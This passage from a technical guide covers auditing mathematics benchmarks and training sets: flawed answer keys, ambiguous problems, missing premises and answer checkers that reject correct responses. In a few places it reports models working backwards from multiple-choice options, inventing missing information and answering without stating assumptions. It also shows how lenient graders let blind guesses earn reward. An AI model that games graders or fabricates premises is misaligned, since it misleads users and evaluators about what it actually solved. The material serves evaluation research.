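Suppose six models score 95, 90, 85, 60, 55 and 50 on the rest of a test. The top three answer 7 to the marble problem and the bottom three answer 6. The correlation between a correct mark on this item and the score on the rest is +0.97 if the reference answer is 7, and −0.97 if it is 6, because every mark is reversed.

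Truong and colleagues use three statistics of this kind, all of which should be zero or above for a sound item:

- The item-total correlation compares marks on the item with total scores, much as in the example.
- The average tetrachoric correlation compares the item with every other item in turn. It treats each right or wrong mark as a continuous trait that did or did not pass a threshold, estimates the correlation between the two traits, and averages the results.
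- The scalability coefficient measures how far the item's covariance with the other items exceeds what chance would produce.

Reviewers inspected the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks, as ranked by average tetrachoric correlation. In the benchmark where this worked best, 42 of the 50 flagged questions (84%) had real faults. In GSM8K, the reviewer also found 16 invalid questions that an earlier revision had missed.

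The 84% is the highest figure rather than a typical one, and it includes questions on which only the grading was at fault. One GSM8K example asks for the price of 20 popsicles at \$0.25 and 4 ice cream bars at \$0.50. The reference answer, 7, is right, but the grader rejected "\$7.00". By the definitions used here, the item is sound and the checker needs fixing. Precision also doesn't measure how many flawed items the list misses. The earlier revision had marked 88 of the 997 GSM8K questions as invalid, so even if all 50 flags were correct, they would cover only 57% of the invalid questions.

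Correlation misses some flawed items. If the reference answer is wrong and no model ever gives it, every model fails, so the marks don't vary and no correlation can be calculated. Repeated solutions would expose such an item. Correlation can also flag sound items, since an item that tests a different skill from the rest can have a negative correlation.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a related signal, based on the highest success rate that an item's fitted curve reaches as ability increases. The strongest models should nearly always answer a sound item correctly, so a low maximum suggests a wrong label.

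These methods suit test sets better than training sets. Truong and colleagues found that precision improved with more models and more varied ones, and they recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. Public leaderboards already hold such results for popular tests, but for a training set of 100,000 problems, 60 models would have to produce six million new solutions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a version that needs much less computation. It uses two models and drops any question on which the strong model does worse than the weak one.

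### Review by people

Reviewers can't read every question, so they read the ones that have been flagged. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned parts of fifteen older tests. They gave every question to several leading models and inspected any question where at least one model's answer differed from the stored answer. They describe their counts of flawed questions as lower bounds, because this method misses a flawed question if every model agrees with the stored answer. This can happen when all the models read an ambiguous question the same way its author did.

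It is worth checking the software before reviewing the items it flags. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, found that their answer extractor had parsed only 44% of one model's responses to a test and counted the rest as wrong. A fault like that would add hundreds of false flags and make the real dataset errors hard to find.

A model can also make a first pass over the flagged items. Truong and colleagues gave o1 the question, the key and some sample responses for 100 GSM8K items, and reported 98% precision in identifying invalid ones. About 30 of the items were invalid, and 93% of those were grading issues like the "\$7.00" above. The result shows that a model recognises equivalent answers well, but it is much weaker evidence that a model can find a wrong key.

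Checking items carefully by hand is slow. Liang and colleagues spent about \$50,000 employing 30 graduate students and 10 reviewers for two months to label 4,000 questions and 2,000 answers. The annotators solved each question before judging it, which makes it harder to overlook a plausible mistake. Their agreement on whether a question was correct was 0.88 for questions based on GSM8K and 0.72 for those based on MATH, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even trained annotators disagree about some flaws, and more often on harder problems.

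One review may not be enough either. *OptiMind* (2025) describes how specialists spent a month checking tests of optimisation modelling, going over each four times. They found errors in 50% of one original test and 41% of another, even though earlier work had claimed the tests were correct. They also found five issues in a version that another team had already cleaned.

### Estimating what remains

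Suppose a dataset has 1,000 items and 50 of them have wrong reference answers. The checks flag 45 of these, along with 38 sound items that were too hard for the solver, so 54% of the 83 flags are correct. Deleting all 83 items without review removes 90% of the errors but also loses 38 sound problems, probably some of the most difficult ones. If experts review the flags, the builder can keep those 38, but the experts have to check all 83 problems.

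Precision, the share of flags that are correct, depends heavily on how many reference answers are wrong. The same checks flag 90% of wrong answers and 4% of sound items. If only 10 of the 1,000 reference answers were wrong, the checks would flag 9 of them and about 40 sound items, so only 18% of the flags would be correct. A precision figure from one dataset therefore doesn't apply to a dataset with a different error rate.

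In the original example, 5 of the 917 unflagged items are wrong, and the builder can't learn this from the flags. To find out, the builder needs to have someone solve a random sample of the unflagged items from scratch. A sample of 100 has a 56% chance of containing none of the 5 wrong items.

Finding none doesn't mean that none exist. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ items is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the sample leaves plausible at the usual 95% confidence level:

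$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a reviewer finds no errors in 100 items, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3%, or 27 of the 917 items, although the true number is 5. To lower the limit to 1%, the builder would need about 300 items with no errors found. The calculation assumes that the reviewer notices every error. If the reviewer catches only 80% of them, the limit for 100 items rises to about 3.7%.

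In *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) recomputed NuminaMath's answers with a mathematics model and kept the solutions that a reward model scored highly, which left 452,000 problems. Human evaluators checked a random sample of 100 and found about 85% of the answers correct. If the sample is representative, about 68,000 of the accepted answers were wrong, although with so small a sample the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 23%. The team also tried a majority vote among NuminaMath's own solutions and those of two models, but it was less accurate.

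### Correct, widen, drop or keep

After confirming that an item is flawed, a dataset builder can correct it, accept more answers, drop it, or keep it to test whether a model notices the flaw.

Correction works best when the problem is sound and only the reference answer is wrong. Changing the answer from 6 to 7 makes the marble problem usable again. When Vendrow and colleagues cleaned six mathematics tests, they relabelled only 7 questions and removed 76 badly written ones, because there was often no simple way to fix the wording. Liang and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 could correct flawed questions. The models corrected at least 90% of those with unclear wording or unrealistic results, but only about half of those with missing or contradictory conditions.

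Correcting one problem among 50,000 in a training set is rarely worth an expert's time, unless the error is in a source such as NuminaMath, where one correction can reach every dataset that copies from it. A repair to a training set can also change the problem, as long as the new version has a correct answer. In a test set, each item matters more and may be expensive to replace, and Epoch AI repaired most of FrontierMath's faulty problems instead of removing them. After such repairs, old and new scores are not comparable until someone regrades the old responses. If the corrected answer came from a model, as with some of the Leipzig questions, that model has an advantage on the item, so a person should confirm the answer independently.

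Accepting more answers works for problems with incomplete reference answers and for some ambiguous problems. Zhu and Kang did this when they rechecked training data. Their prompt told the model to list all the correct answers if there were several, and their grading prompt accepted any one of them. This prevents false rejections and keeps the problem in the dataset. But each extra answer is another way to earn the reward by mistake. The same grading prompt accepted a bare "Yes" to a yes-or-no question even when the stored answer was an exact solution, so half of all blind guesses might pass. An overly generous key wrongly awards a point or two on a test set, but it is more serious in training because the model trains on the item repeatedly and learns from whatever the checker accepts.

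Dropping the item is the easiest choice and usually the right one for a training set, where another problem can take its place. Dropping items that nobody has reviewed is risky because this removes the hard problems first. Chen and colleagues found that training on harder problems in the later stages improved their model significantly. Losing a problem that the current model never solves does little harm at first, but a stronger model might learn from it later, so it makes sense to store rejected problems and run them through a better solver instead of deleting them. In a test set, dropping items makes the score more trustworthy but also changes what it measures. If most of the dropped items are geometry problems with missing diagrams, the test now covers less geometry.

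A flawed item can be kept to test whether a model notices the flaw, but it needs a new reference answer. Under the old one, a model gets almost no credit for noticing, as happened with the Omni-MATH problems that had missing images. The new reference answer has to state what is wrong with the problem, and the checker has to judge whether the response identified it. This works for problems with a missing or contradictory condition, but not for sound problems with a wrong reference answer, because their statements contain no flaw.

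Flawed problems kept to check whether a model notices the flaw belong in a separate test with its own score, mixed with sound problems so that a model can't do well by objecting to everything. Liang and colleagues used equal numbers of each. Training needs the same mixture, or the model may learn to call a hard problem flawed when it can't solve it. Writing flawed problems on purpose is also difficult. Vendrow and colleagues found that many deliberately unanswerable questions in SQuAD2.0, a reading test, were ambiguous or made no sense, such as "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?"

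## Problems with more than one defensible answer

A stored answer that is correct but incomplete can lead to false rejections. This happens in several kinds of problem, which need different treatment. A condition from number theory can illustrate them all: $mn-1$ divides $m^2+n^2$, where $m$ and $n$ are positive integers.

- Any solution will do. The question asks for one such pair. Both (2, 1) and (3, 1) are right, so the checker has to accept pairs that nobody stored.
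- The question asks for every solution, and the reference answer lists only some. There is just one complete answer, so someone has to correct the reference answer.
- The wording has two readings. The question asks how many such pairs have both numbers at most 100. There are 12 if (2, 1) and (1, 2) count separately, and 6 if they count as one. Either the question needs another word or the dataset needs both answers.
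- An assumption or a figure is missing. The question asks which pairs in a table meet the condition, and the dataset has no table. No answer follows, so the checker should accept a reply that points out what is missing.

### A list of solutions that stops too early

Omni-MATH contains the version from a USA team selection test, which asks for every ordered pair "in explicit form". The reference answer is (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3). All four are correct, but (9, 2) also works, since $9 \times 2 - 1 = 17$ divides $9^2 + 2^2 = 85$.

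The quotient is 5 for the stored pairs as well, so all of these pairs satisfy $m^2+n^2 = 5(mn-1)$. For a fixed $n$, this is a quadratic equation in $m$:

$$m^2 - 5nm + (n^2+5) = 0$$

Its two roots add up to $5n$ and have a positive product. If one root is a positive whole number, the other is too, so every pair $(m, n)$ comes with a second pair $(5n-m, n)$. This produces new solutions without end:

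1. Fix $n = 2$. Since (1, 2) is a solution, one root is 1 and the other is $10 - 1 = 9$. This gives (9, 2).
2. Fix $n = 9$. Order doesn't matter, so one root is 2 and the other is $45 - 2 = 43$. This gives (43, 9), and indeed $43 \times 9 - 1 = 386$ and $1849 + 81 = 1930 = 5 \times 386$.
3. Fix $n = 43$. One root is 9 and the other is $215 - 9 = 206$, which gives (206, 43).

Starting from (1, 3) gives (14, 3), (67, 14) and so on. No other quotient is possible, because running the same step backwards from any pair, whatever its quotient, leads to smaller and smaller pairs until one of the numbers is 1. If $n = 1$, then $m-1$ has to divide $m^2+1 = (m-1)(m+1)+2$, so it divides 2. Then $m$ is 2 or 3, and the quotient is 5 in both cases.

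The solution stored in Omni-MATH also works backwards to the smallest pairs. It correctly finds that these have $n = 1$, but then presents them as the only pairs. A reviewer who follows the algebra but skims the last step could easily miss the error.

Ballon and colleagues noticed the gap because GPT-5 gave the complete infinite family and their two model-based checkers disagreed about it. GPT-5 mini, instructed to treat the reference answer as correct, rejected the response for including extra pairs such as (2, 9). Omni-Judge accepted it because it included the four stored pairs. The verdict was right, but the reason was bad because the same test would accept "all pairs of positive integers", which also includes those four.

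### Readings that depend on a convention

Many ambiguities come from conventions that a problem's author takes for granted, such as whether the order of a pair counts. In one problem, the pairs with both numbers at most 100 are neighbours in the chain 43, 9, 2, 1, 3, 14, 67. The chain has six neighbouring pairs, so the answer is 6 if order doesn't count and 12 if it does.

Mathematicians disagree on whether zero is a natural number, and the choice can change an answer even more. If the problem said "natural numbers" instead of "positive integers", a reader who includes zero would count every pair $(0, n)$ as a solution, because $m = 0$ makes $mn-1$ equal to −1, which divides every integer. Unclear endpoints also change answers, but by less. There are 33 whole numbers between 9 and 43, or 35 if 9 and 43 are included.

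In all these examples, a response that correctly follows one of the readings contains no mathematical mistake. If the author's intention is known, adding "ordered", "positive" or "inclusive" to the statement takes less work than storing two answers. If the intention is unknown, choosing a reading just because it fits the stored answer assumes that the stored answer is right.

### When the figure or a number is missing

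One Omni-MATH problem reads, "What is the perimeter of the figure shown if x=3?" The dataset omits the figure, but the reference answer, 23, depends on side lengths in the original drawing. GPT-5 replied that it didn't have the figure and requested either the diagram or the side lengths and how the segments connect. Omni-Judge marked this wrong on the grounds that a reference answer of 23 implied that a complete solution must exist.

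Ballon and colleagues confirmed 28 such replies by hand, including this one. For the other 33 problems with images, GPT-5 either made extra assumptions or didn't need the figure, so a rule that deletes every problem with an image will remove some usable ones.

The opposite error also occurs. Another problem asks for the smallest positive integer that appears in no problem statement at a 2023 contest. Nobody could solve this without the contest papers, but GPT-5 gave the reference answer, 22, possibly because the papers were in its training data.

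When a number is missing instead of a figure, a useful partial answer is often possible. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, removed information from sound problems to study this. One of their originals describes a contest with ten questions, in which a student gains 5 points for each correct answer and loses 2 for each wrong one. Olivia answers every question and scores 29, so she got 7 right. The altered version leaves out the 5 and the 2. If a correct answer gains $a$ points and a wrong one loses $b$, the number of correct answers is

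$$c = \frac{29 + 10b}{a + b}$$

With $a = 5$ and $b = 2$ this gives 7, but with $a = 4$ and $b = 7$ it gives 9. A response that gives the formula has done all the mathematics the problem statement allows, but a checker whose reference answer is 7 will reject it.

### Four ways to store the answers

The table shows what a dataset could store for different questions about the pairs.

| What the dataset stores | Example | Main weakness |
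|---|---|---|
| A set of accepted answers | The 12 ordered pairs with both numbers at most 100 | Needs a finite list, or a formula that the checker can compare |
| A program that tests the property | A test that $m$ and $n$ are positive integers and the division leaves no remainder | Doesn't show whether a response found every pair |
| A separate answer for each reading | 12 for ordered pairs, 6 for unordered pairs | Fails on readings that nobody listed |
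| A rewritten question with one integer answer | 1,653, the sum of all numbers below 1,000 that occur in such pairs | A computer search can replace the reasoning |

A set of accepted answers also needs a rule for how many of them a response must give. Any one of the twelve pairs is enough if the question asks for one, but if it asks for all of them, the response must give all twelve and no others. A grading prompt that accepts any one stored answer, like the one Zhu and Kang used, could reward (2, 1) alone on a question that asks for every pair.

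Comparing sets takes better software than comparing numbers. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, built a training set of 248,000 problems whose answers are sets, intervals, inequalities, equations, matrices or piecewise functions. They gathered 168 cases in which OpenAI's o3 and math-verify, a widely used rule-based checker, disagreed about whether two answers were equivalent. According to human labels, o3 was right in 94% of them. A dataset that stores answers like these therefore usually needs a strong model to check every response, which can mean millions of checks during training. Their test set also leaves out problems that ask several questions at once, partly because it is hard to decide how much credit a half-correct response deserves.

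A checking program suits questions where any valid object is a correct answer. For the pairs, the program needs only a few lines, though a careless version would crash on (1, 1), which makes $mn-1$ zero. Checkers for harder problems take more work to write. *MathConstruct* (2025) presents a test made up of problems that ask for a construction. Each problem's author had to write a function that produces valid solutions, and the team used a coding agent to find problems that brute force could solve. After revisions, the team discarded 37 problems with faults it couldn't fix and kept 121.

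The program may also test a slightly different property from the one in the question. *ComBench* (2026) describes an audit in which a model checks whether the original problem, the instructions, a sample solution and the code all express the same mathematical claim. If the task description is wrong, the problem is specified again; if only the code is wrong, the team regenerates it.

*The Endless Exam* (2026) reports a more direct test of checking programs, in which two sets of verifiers used separate code for the mathematics. The two sets agreed on all 69 reference constructions and on every model construction that the main verifier accepted, and they rejected every deliberately invalid example. This is good evidence that false acceptances are rare, but weaker evidence about false rejections, because the comparison left out the model constructions that the main verifier rejected. The two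 sets also shared the code that extracts answers, so a fault there would affect both.

The practice of storing a separate answer for each interpretation of a question started outside mathematics. AmbigQA, a 2020 dataset of general-knowledge questions, pairs each interpretation of an ambiguous question with its own answer, as *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) describes. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) proposes that models reply in the same format, stating the interpretation behind each answer.

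In *FlowEdit*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) made 5,000 mathematics problems in this format, most of them with contradictory conditions. One is about the cost of concrete for a warehouse foundation 20 metres long and 0.6 metres deep, at \$300 per cubic metre. The architect's plans make the width 60% of the length, or 12 metres, but the building code requires at least 15 metres. The dataset stores two answers, \$43,200 if the width follows the plans and \$54,000 if it follows the code.

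Each problem took several model calls to design a conflict, write the problem around it, solve each version separately and check the results. A separate program recalculated the arithmetic, and people checked a sample. This works because the conflict is known before the problem is written. With a scraped problem, someone has to find the possible readings first and can easily miss one.

In another problem from the same dataset, a jar holds 5 blue and 15 red marbles, and the task is to count the ways to select 3 with at least one blue. The dataset stores a single answer, 685, which treats every marble as distinct. If marbles of the same colour are identical, like the yellow ones in Tom's problem, the answer is 3, because the selection can contain one, two or three blue marbles. Most problem writers would probably mean 685. But the dataset labels the problem as having only one valid answer,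 which is true only under a convention that the problem statement doesn't mention.

### What rewriting does to a problem

Rewriting questions to have one integer answer, as in DAPO-Math-17k, makes answers very easy to check. In *RIMO*, Chen, Qin and Shu (2025) rewrote 335 problems from International Mathematical Olympiad papers and shortlists so that a checker only needs to compare two strings. A problem that asks for all integer triples $(a,b,c)$ with some property might instead ask for the sum of $a+b+c$ over all such triples. A problem that asks for a proof that several circles meet at one point might instead ask how many points they share.

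The new question often tests less than the old one. For the mn − 1 problem, a program can try every pair below 1,000 and reach the sum of 1,653 without finding the rule that generates the pairs, which the original question asked for, or proving that no other pairs exist. It also matters which integer the new question asks for. The sum requires both branches of pairs, but a response can find the largest number below 1,000 in any pair, 987, even if it misses the whole branch that starts from (1, 3).

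Rewriting can also introduce faults. One olympiad problem concerns an $n \times n$ table whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $ij/(n+1)$, rounded down. The original solution correctly shows that the entries add up to $\frac{1}{4}n^2(n-1)$ exactly when $n+1$ is prime. In the RIMO version, the task is to find the smallest $n \geq 1$ that has this property and isn't itself prime, and the stored answer is 4. The correct answer is 1, because the table's only entry is then 0, the formula also gives 0, and 1 isn't prime.

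If a model rewrites a problem and writes code to calculate the new answer, a successful run doesn't show that the answer is correct. *RePro* (2026) includes a rewritten problem whose program ran normally but returned the wrong answer. A separate verification step caught the error.

Answers that are small integers are easier to guess. In RIMO, 96 of the 335 answers are 0 or 1, and about two-thirds of those problems are effectively true-or-false questions. A program that answered 0 or 1 at random on every problem would score about 14% on the whole test, almost as much as the weakest model in the study, which scored 16%. All ten models did better on these 96 problems than on the full set, by 8 to 30 percentage points. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 37% on the full set and 67% on the 96. Guessing may not explain the whole difference, because some of the 96 may be easier problems. In training,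 a random guess of 0 or 1 on one of these problems would still earn the reward about half the time.

Turning a problem into multiple choice has a similar drawback. When Aggarwal and colleagues removed the options from multiple-choice questions in mathematics and engineering, o3's score fell from 69% to 63%, and the score of Qwen3-235B, a larger open model, fell from 69% to 56%. On one problem the team examined closely, Qwen3-235B had worked backwards from the options.

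### How models respond when a premise is missing or false

Models sometimes recognise that a problem is incomplete and answer it anyway. *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025) reports that in about 20% of failures on problems with missing premises, the model recognised in its reasoning that it needed to ask for information but didn't ask. The models' reasoning was also much longer on these problems. When the question itself was missing, their reasoning was shorter than usual, and they tended to invent a question they could answer quickly.

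A model may also fail to object when a question supplies a number that the source passage doesn't support. In an example from *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), a problem gives no prices but asks for a total in dollars. When the question adds that Jones was born in Ohio, the model replies that the total can't be determined. When it instead adds that Jones sells each item for \$3, the model multiplies by 14 and answers \$42. Using the \$3 is defensible because the question introduces it with "given that", which usually signals something to assume. Some responses to other questions are harder to defend because they wrongly attributed the added fact to the source passage.

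*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested whether models reject flawed problems, using 30 pairs of mechanics problems, each with a sound version and a physically impossible one. Three recent models, given no warning that some problems might be flawed, failed to reject the impossible version in 12 of 90 cases (13%). In a later test of four models from one provider, Yang and Wang replaced the reply option "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for an explanation of the defect. Rejections rose significantly for three models, but three also solved fewer of the sound problems. Inviting models to object can therefore reduce their accuracy on sound problems, at least in mechanics.

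The study by Tong and colleagues is the most informative about training. They made 120,000 problems with missing premises and rewarded five kinds of response differently. The table applies their reward scale to the contest problem with the missing point values.

| Response | Training reward | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| Asks how many points each answer gains or loses | 1.0 | 100 |
| Gives the formula with $a$ and $b$ | 0.6 | 75 |
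| Explains that information is missing and stops | 0.3 | 50 |
| Openly assumes 5 and 2, then answers 7 | −0.3 | 25 |
| Answers 7 without mentioning the assumption | −1.0 | 0 |

The order is a judgement about what helps a user. A student who can't ask the teacher might prefer the formula to a clarifying question, and it is often reasonable to answer a sloppy problem under a clearly stated assumption.

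On a separate test of 274 problems, GPT-5 scored 20 out of 100, which means many of its answers relied on invented information. Qwen3-8B scored 22.8 after initial training on the team's data. Further reinforcement learning on sound problems alone, with a reward for the correct final answer, lowered its score to 8.7. The structured reward raised it to 51.7, and a simpler reward for replying "I don't know" raised it to 48.7. The small difference between these two scores is partly due to the test using the same scale as the structured reward.

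The model may still have been able to recognise missing information after its score dropped to 8.7. On another set of unanswerable word problems, training on sound problems reduced the same kind of score from 33.5 to 8.8. But when the prompt allowed "I don't know" as an answer, the model gave that answer on about 74% of the problems, compared with 73% before training. Rewarding only definite answers seems to have made the model less likely to object unless the prompt allowed it. The effect also varied between models. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 3.3 to 6.2 after the same kind of training.

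In shorter runs, raising the share of problems with missing premises in the training data from 10% to 50% increased the score on the 274 problems from 28 to 53 but lowered accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 63% to 53%. The team chose 30% as a compromise.

Some of the loss could come from problems wrongly labelled unanswerable. The team's automatic filter had a precision of 94.4% on an expert-labelled sample. If that rate holds for all 120,000 training problems, about 6,700 of them were answerable, and a correct definite answer to any of those would get the lowest reward.

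*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports no such loss on hard mathematics. After reinforcement learning on problems with missing premises, one model solved 86.9% of 450 Omni-MATH problems at least once in eight attempts, up from 86.4%, and another solved 77.8%, up from 76.7%. These gains are only two and five problems, so they show little more than that there was no large loss. A model can also start refusing to answer a problem in several of its eight attempts after training and still be counted as solving it.

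The results for contradictory premises are harder to interpret. On *FlowEdit*, GPT-5 gave exactly the stored set of answers 27% of the time, whether or not the prompt asked for alternatives. A small model that Tang and colleagues trained on the same kind of data reached 47%. But when asked for alternatives, GPT-5 also matched the stored answer on fewer than 20% of the problems that have only one, even though these are at most early-college level and it can solve much harder problems. Many of the mismatches therefore probably come from the answer format or from readings that the dataset doesn't list. The trained model had the advantage of learning which readings the dataset's builders intended.

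## Correct answers that the checker rejects because of their form

A correct response can get zero reward even when the problem itself is sound, as with the boxed "seven" in the problem about Tom's marbles. The same value can be written in many ways, and the checker has to recognise them.

### The steps of a rule-based checker

A rule-based checker such as Hugging Face's *Math-Verify* goes through five steps, the last two of which need an expression that SymPy can handle:

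1. Extraction: the checker searches the response for a final answer, starting with specific patterns such as a LaTeX box and moving on to general ones such as any number. If a pattern matches in several places, Math-Verify tries the last place first.
2. Normalisation: it removes spacing commands and units, and repairs common mistakes such as a fraction command without braces.
3. String comparison: it accepts the answer if the two cleaned texts are identical.
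4. Numeric comparison: it calculates both values and accepts them if they are close enough.
5. Symbolic comparison: it subtracts one expression from the other and accepts the answer if SymPy can simplify the difference to zero.

The checker accepts an answer that matches in any of the last three steps. Suppose the reference answer is 1/3, and four responses box 1/3, 12/36, 0.333 and "1/3." with the full stop inside the box.

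| Boxed answer | String comparison | Numeric comparison within 0.01% | Symbolic comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | Match | Match | Match |
| 12/36 | No match | Match | Match |
| 0.333 | No match | No match | No match |
| "1/3." | Match if step 2 removes the full stop | Same | Same |

Most of these verdicts depend on how the checker is configured. A checker that only compares strings rejects 12/36. It also rejects 1/3 if the dataset stores the fraction as a LaTeX command and the checker doesn't convert between notations. The full stop can change the verdict in every column because a parser that can't read "1/3." passes nothing to the later steps.

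Whether a checker accepts 0.333 for 1/3 depends on its tolerance. The two differ by 0.1%, so a limit of 0.01% excludes 0.333, but a checker that rounds both numbers to three decimal places accepts it. One that rounds to six places accepts 0.333333 but not 0.333. Since 0.333 isn't equal to 1/3, rejecting it is right unless the problem asks for a rounded answer.

The way a checker extracts the answer can also affect whether a response is marked correct. XTuner, an open training toolkit, has a strict setting that requires four hash signs before the number and a flexible one that takes the last number in the response. Suppose a response to the problem about Tom's marbles ends, "There are 7 groups, and in 6 of them the colours differ." The strict setting finds no answer and the flexible one finds 6, so both miss the correct answer, 7.

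The reward function for MATH in TorchRL, a reinforcement-learning library from PyTorch, compares answers symbolically if Math-Verify is installed and otherwise compares strings after removing white space. The same training script could therefore reward an unsimplified fraction such as 12/36 on one computer and not on another.

The way a checker extracts answers can change the ranking of models. Hugging Face used to run a public leaderboard whose checker was designed for responses that ended with one particular sentence and couldn't extract answers from LaTeX boxes. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that after the company replaced this checker and regraded all 3,751 models, the average score on 1,324 hard MATH problems rose by 4.66 percentage points. The scores of DeepSeek's models, which usually box their answers, almost tripled.

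### An audit of four configurations

*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested checkers on rewritten reference answers instead of model responses. The September 2026 audit started with 4,990 reference answers, 2,990 from GSM8K, MATH and Big-Math and 2,000 synthetic. Some rewrites preserved the answer's meaning, for example by adding a line break or leaving a fraction unreduced. Any rejection of these is certainly an error, so nobody has to label the results. Other rewrites changed the value, for example by adding 1, to test for false acceptances. The audit collected 307,420 verdicts from four configurations.

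| Configuration | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Verdict on unreduced fractions |
|---|---|---|
| String normaliser based on DeepSeekMath's | 95.2% | Rejected all |
| Cascade of string, numeric and symbolic tests | 87.3% | Crashed on all |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX extraction | 79.9% | Accepted all |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression extraction | 53.8% | Rejected all |

So a response that boxes 12/36 instead of 1/3 would get a reward from only one of the four. The two Math-Verify configurations differ only in their settings, yet they disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites.

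Changes to white space and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures of Math-Verify's LaTeX configuration. It accepted one half as a LaTeX fraction but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop. Xin concludes that the main problem is untidy strings, which are easy to fix, rather than difficult mathematical notation. But the 93.0% also reflects the audit's mix of tests, because about half of all the equivalent rewrites changed white space or punctuation. The configuration rejected 37.2% of those rewrites and 37.5% of the rewritten sets, but there were only 634 rewritten sets. A training dataset whose answers include many sets could therefore lose just as many correct answers to notation. In real responses, the full stop also tends to come after the box, where it does no harm.

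The cascade, by contrast, crashed on 12.7% of equivalent rewrites but judged the rest correctly. A crash and a rejection usually earn the same reward of 0, but they need different fixes, so it helps to log them separately. Counting crashes as rejections would also overstate how well a checker catches wrong answers, because it would get credit for those it crashed on.

The cascade was the only configuration that accepted answers that were off by one. It did so for every reference answer of 10,000 or more and for none below that. Its numeric test allows a relative difference of $10^{-4}$, so it accepts a response $y$ to a reference answer $r$ if

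$$|y - r| \le 10^{-4}\,|r|$$

For a reference answer of 10,000, the right-hand side is 1, so 10,001 passes. For 1,000,000 it is 100, so the checker accepts 200 wrong whole numbers. Only 16% of the numbers in this test were large enough to trigger the fault, and it would never appear in a dataset with only small answers. HKUST NLP's *(Math) Evalution*, the documentation for another checker, gives a default tolerance of $10^{-9}$. With that tolerance, the fault would start at a billion instead of 10,000, but the checker would also reject 0.333333 for 1/3. Comparing whole numbers exactly and using a tolerance only for decimals avoids this trade-off.

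Acceptance rates range from 53.8% to 95.2% across configurations, partly because of the synthetic answers. On answers from real datasets alone, they range from 57.5% to 88.3%, and the string normaliser drops from first place to just behind the cascade. The gap between configurations is still large, but the audit is only weak evidence that simple string cleaning beats symbolic comparison.

### How often checkers reject correct responses

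Models don't write every possible variant equally often, so the audit's rates don't measure how many correct responses a checker will reject in training. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) looked at real responses. They had a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 answer each of more than 250,000 problems four times. Two language models then reviewed the 226,000 responses that contained a boxed answer but failed a rule-based checker called Prime Verifier. A response counted as correct only if both models agreed that it was. By this test, 87,000 of the rejected responses (38.5%) were correct. A manual check of 200 of them confirmed 199.

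The most common cause of these rejections was ordinary language in the response or the reference answer. Formatting was second, and third was differences in notation, such as an interval in one answer and an inequality in the other. The rejection rate varied by source and was above 50% for a set of Chinese school problems.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured checker precision and recall on responses to problems sampled from four training sets. Precision is the share of accepted responses that are correct. Recall is the share of correct responses that the checker accepts, so the false rejection rate is 1 minus recall. They used GPT-4o to label the responses, and its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators on 1,000 examples.

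All three rule-based checkers had a precision of about 0.99 or higher. Their recall on responses from a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 was lower:

| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL, mainly string matching | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Math-Verify | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

One problem asks for the number of points where the diagonals of a polygon with $n$ sides cross. The reference answer is $C_n^4$, the number of ways to choose four corners, and a response gave the same quantity as $n(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)/24$. In another problem, the reference answer is $\pi/4$ and the response gave 45°. The checkers marked both responses wrong.

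Recall was also lower for stronger models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to hard problems that only those models solve, with answers that are harder to compare. If so, a checker that worked well for an older model needs to be tested again before it is used to train a stronger one.

### Why these rates differ

The 38.5% in *TinyV* is the share of rejected responses that were correct, not the share of correct responses that were rejected. This share rises with the model's accuracy, for the same reason that flawed items make up more of a strong model's mismatches. If a checker rejects 10% of correct responses and accepts no wrong ones, correct responses make up 9% of its rejections when half of all responses are correct, 38% when 86% are, and 66% when 95% are.

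The figures in *TinyV* are consistent with the false rejection rates of 5% to 22% that follow from the recall figures above. Four responses to each of 250,000 problems make about a million, of which at most about 774,000 were not rejected. If the checker accepted all of those and they were all correct, it rejected 87,000 of 861,000 correct responses, or 10%. The true rate is higher if many of the 774,000 were wrong or had no boxed answer. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar result for a rule-based checker on MATH-500, which rejected 10.4% of correct responses and accepted no wrong ones.

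The audit gives a stray line break as much weight as any other rewrite, however rarely models produce one, so its figures don't establish a lower bound on false rejections in real responses. Xin describes them as a lower bound because real responses add further difficulties, such as mathematical differences in form. The plain-expression configuration rejected 46.2% of the rewrites it was supposed to handle, but it might reject almost no correct answers from a model that always boxes a cleanly formatted whole number. To estimate the rate of false rejections in a particular training run, the builder has to check a sample of that run's rejected responses.

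The rate can also change during a run. Xu and colleagues found that by the end of training, the checker had rejected at least one correct answer on 46.7% of the problems for one model and 50.5% for another. These counts are cumulative over 12 passes through the data, with 8 responses per problem in each pass, so even a fairly low rate per response would affect many problems.

### Two harder cases

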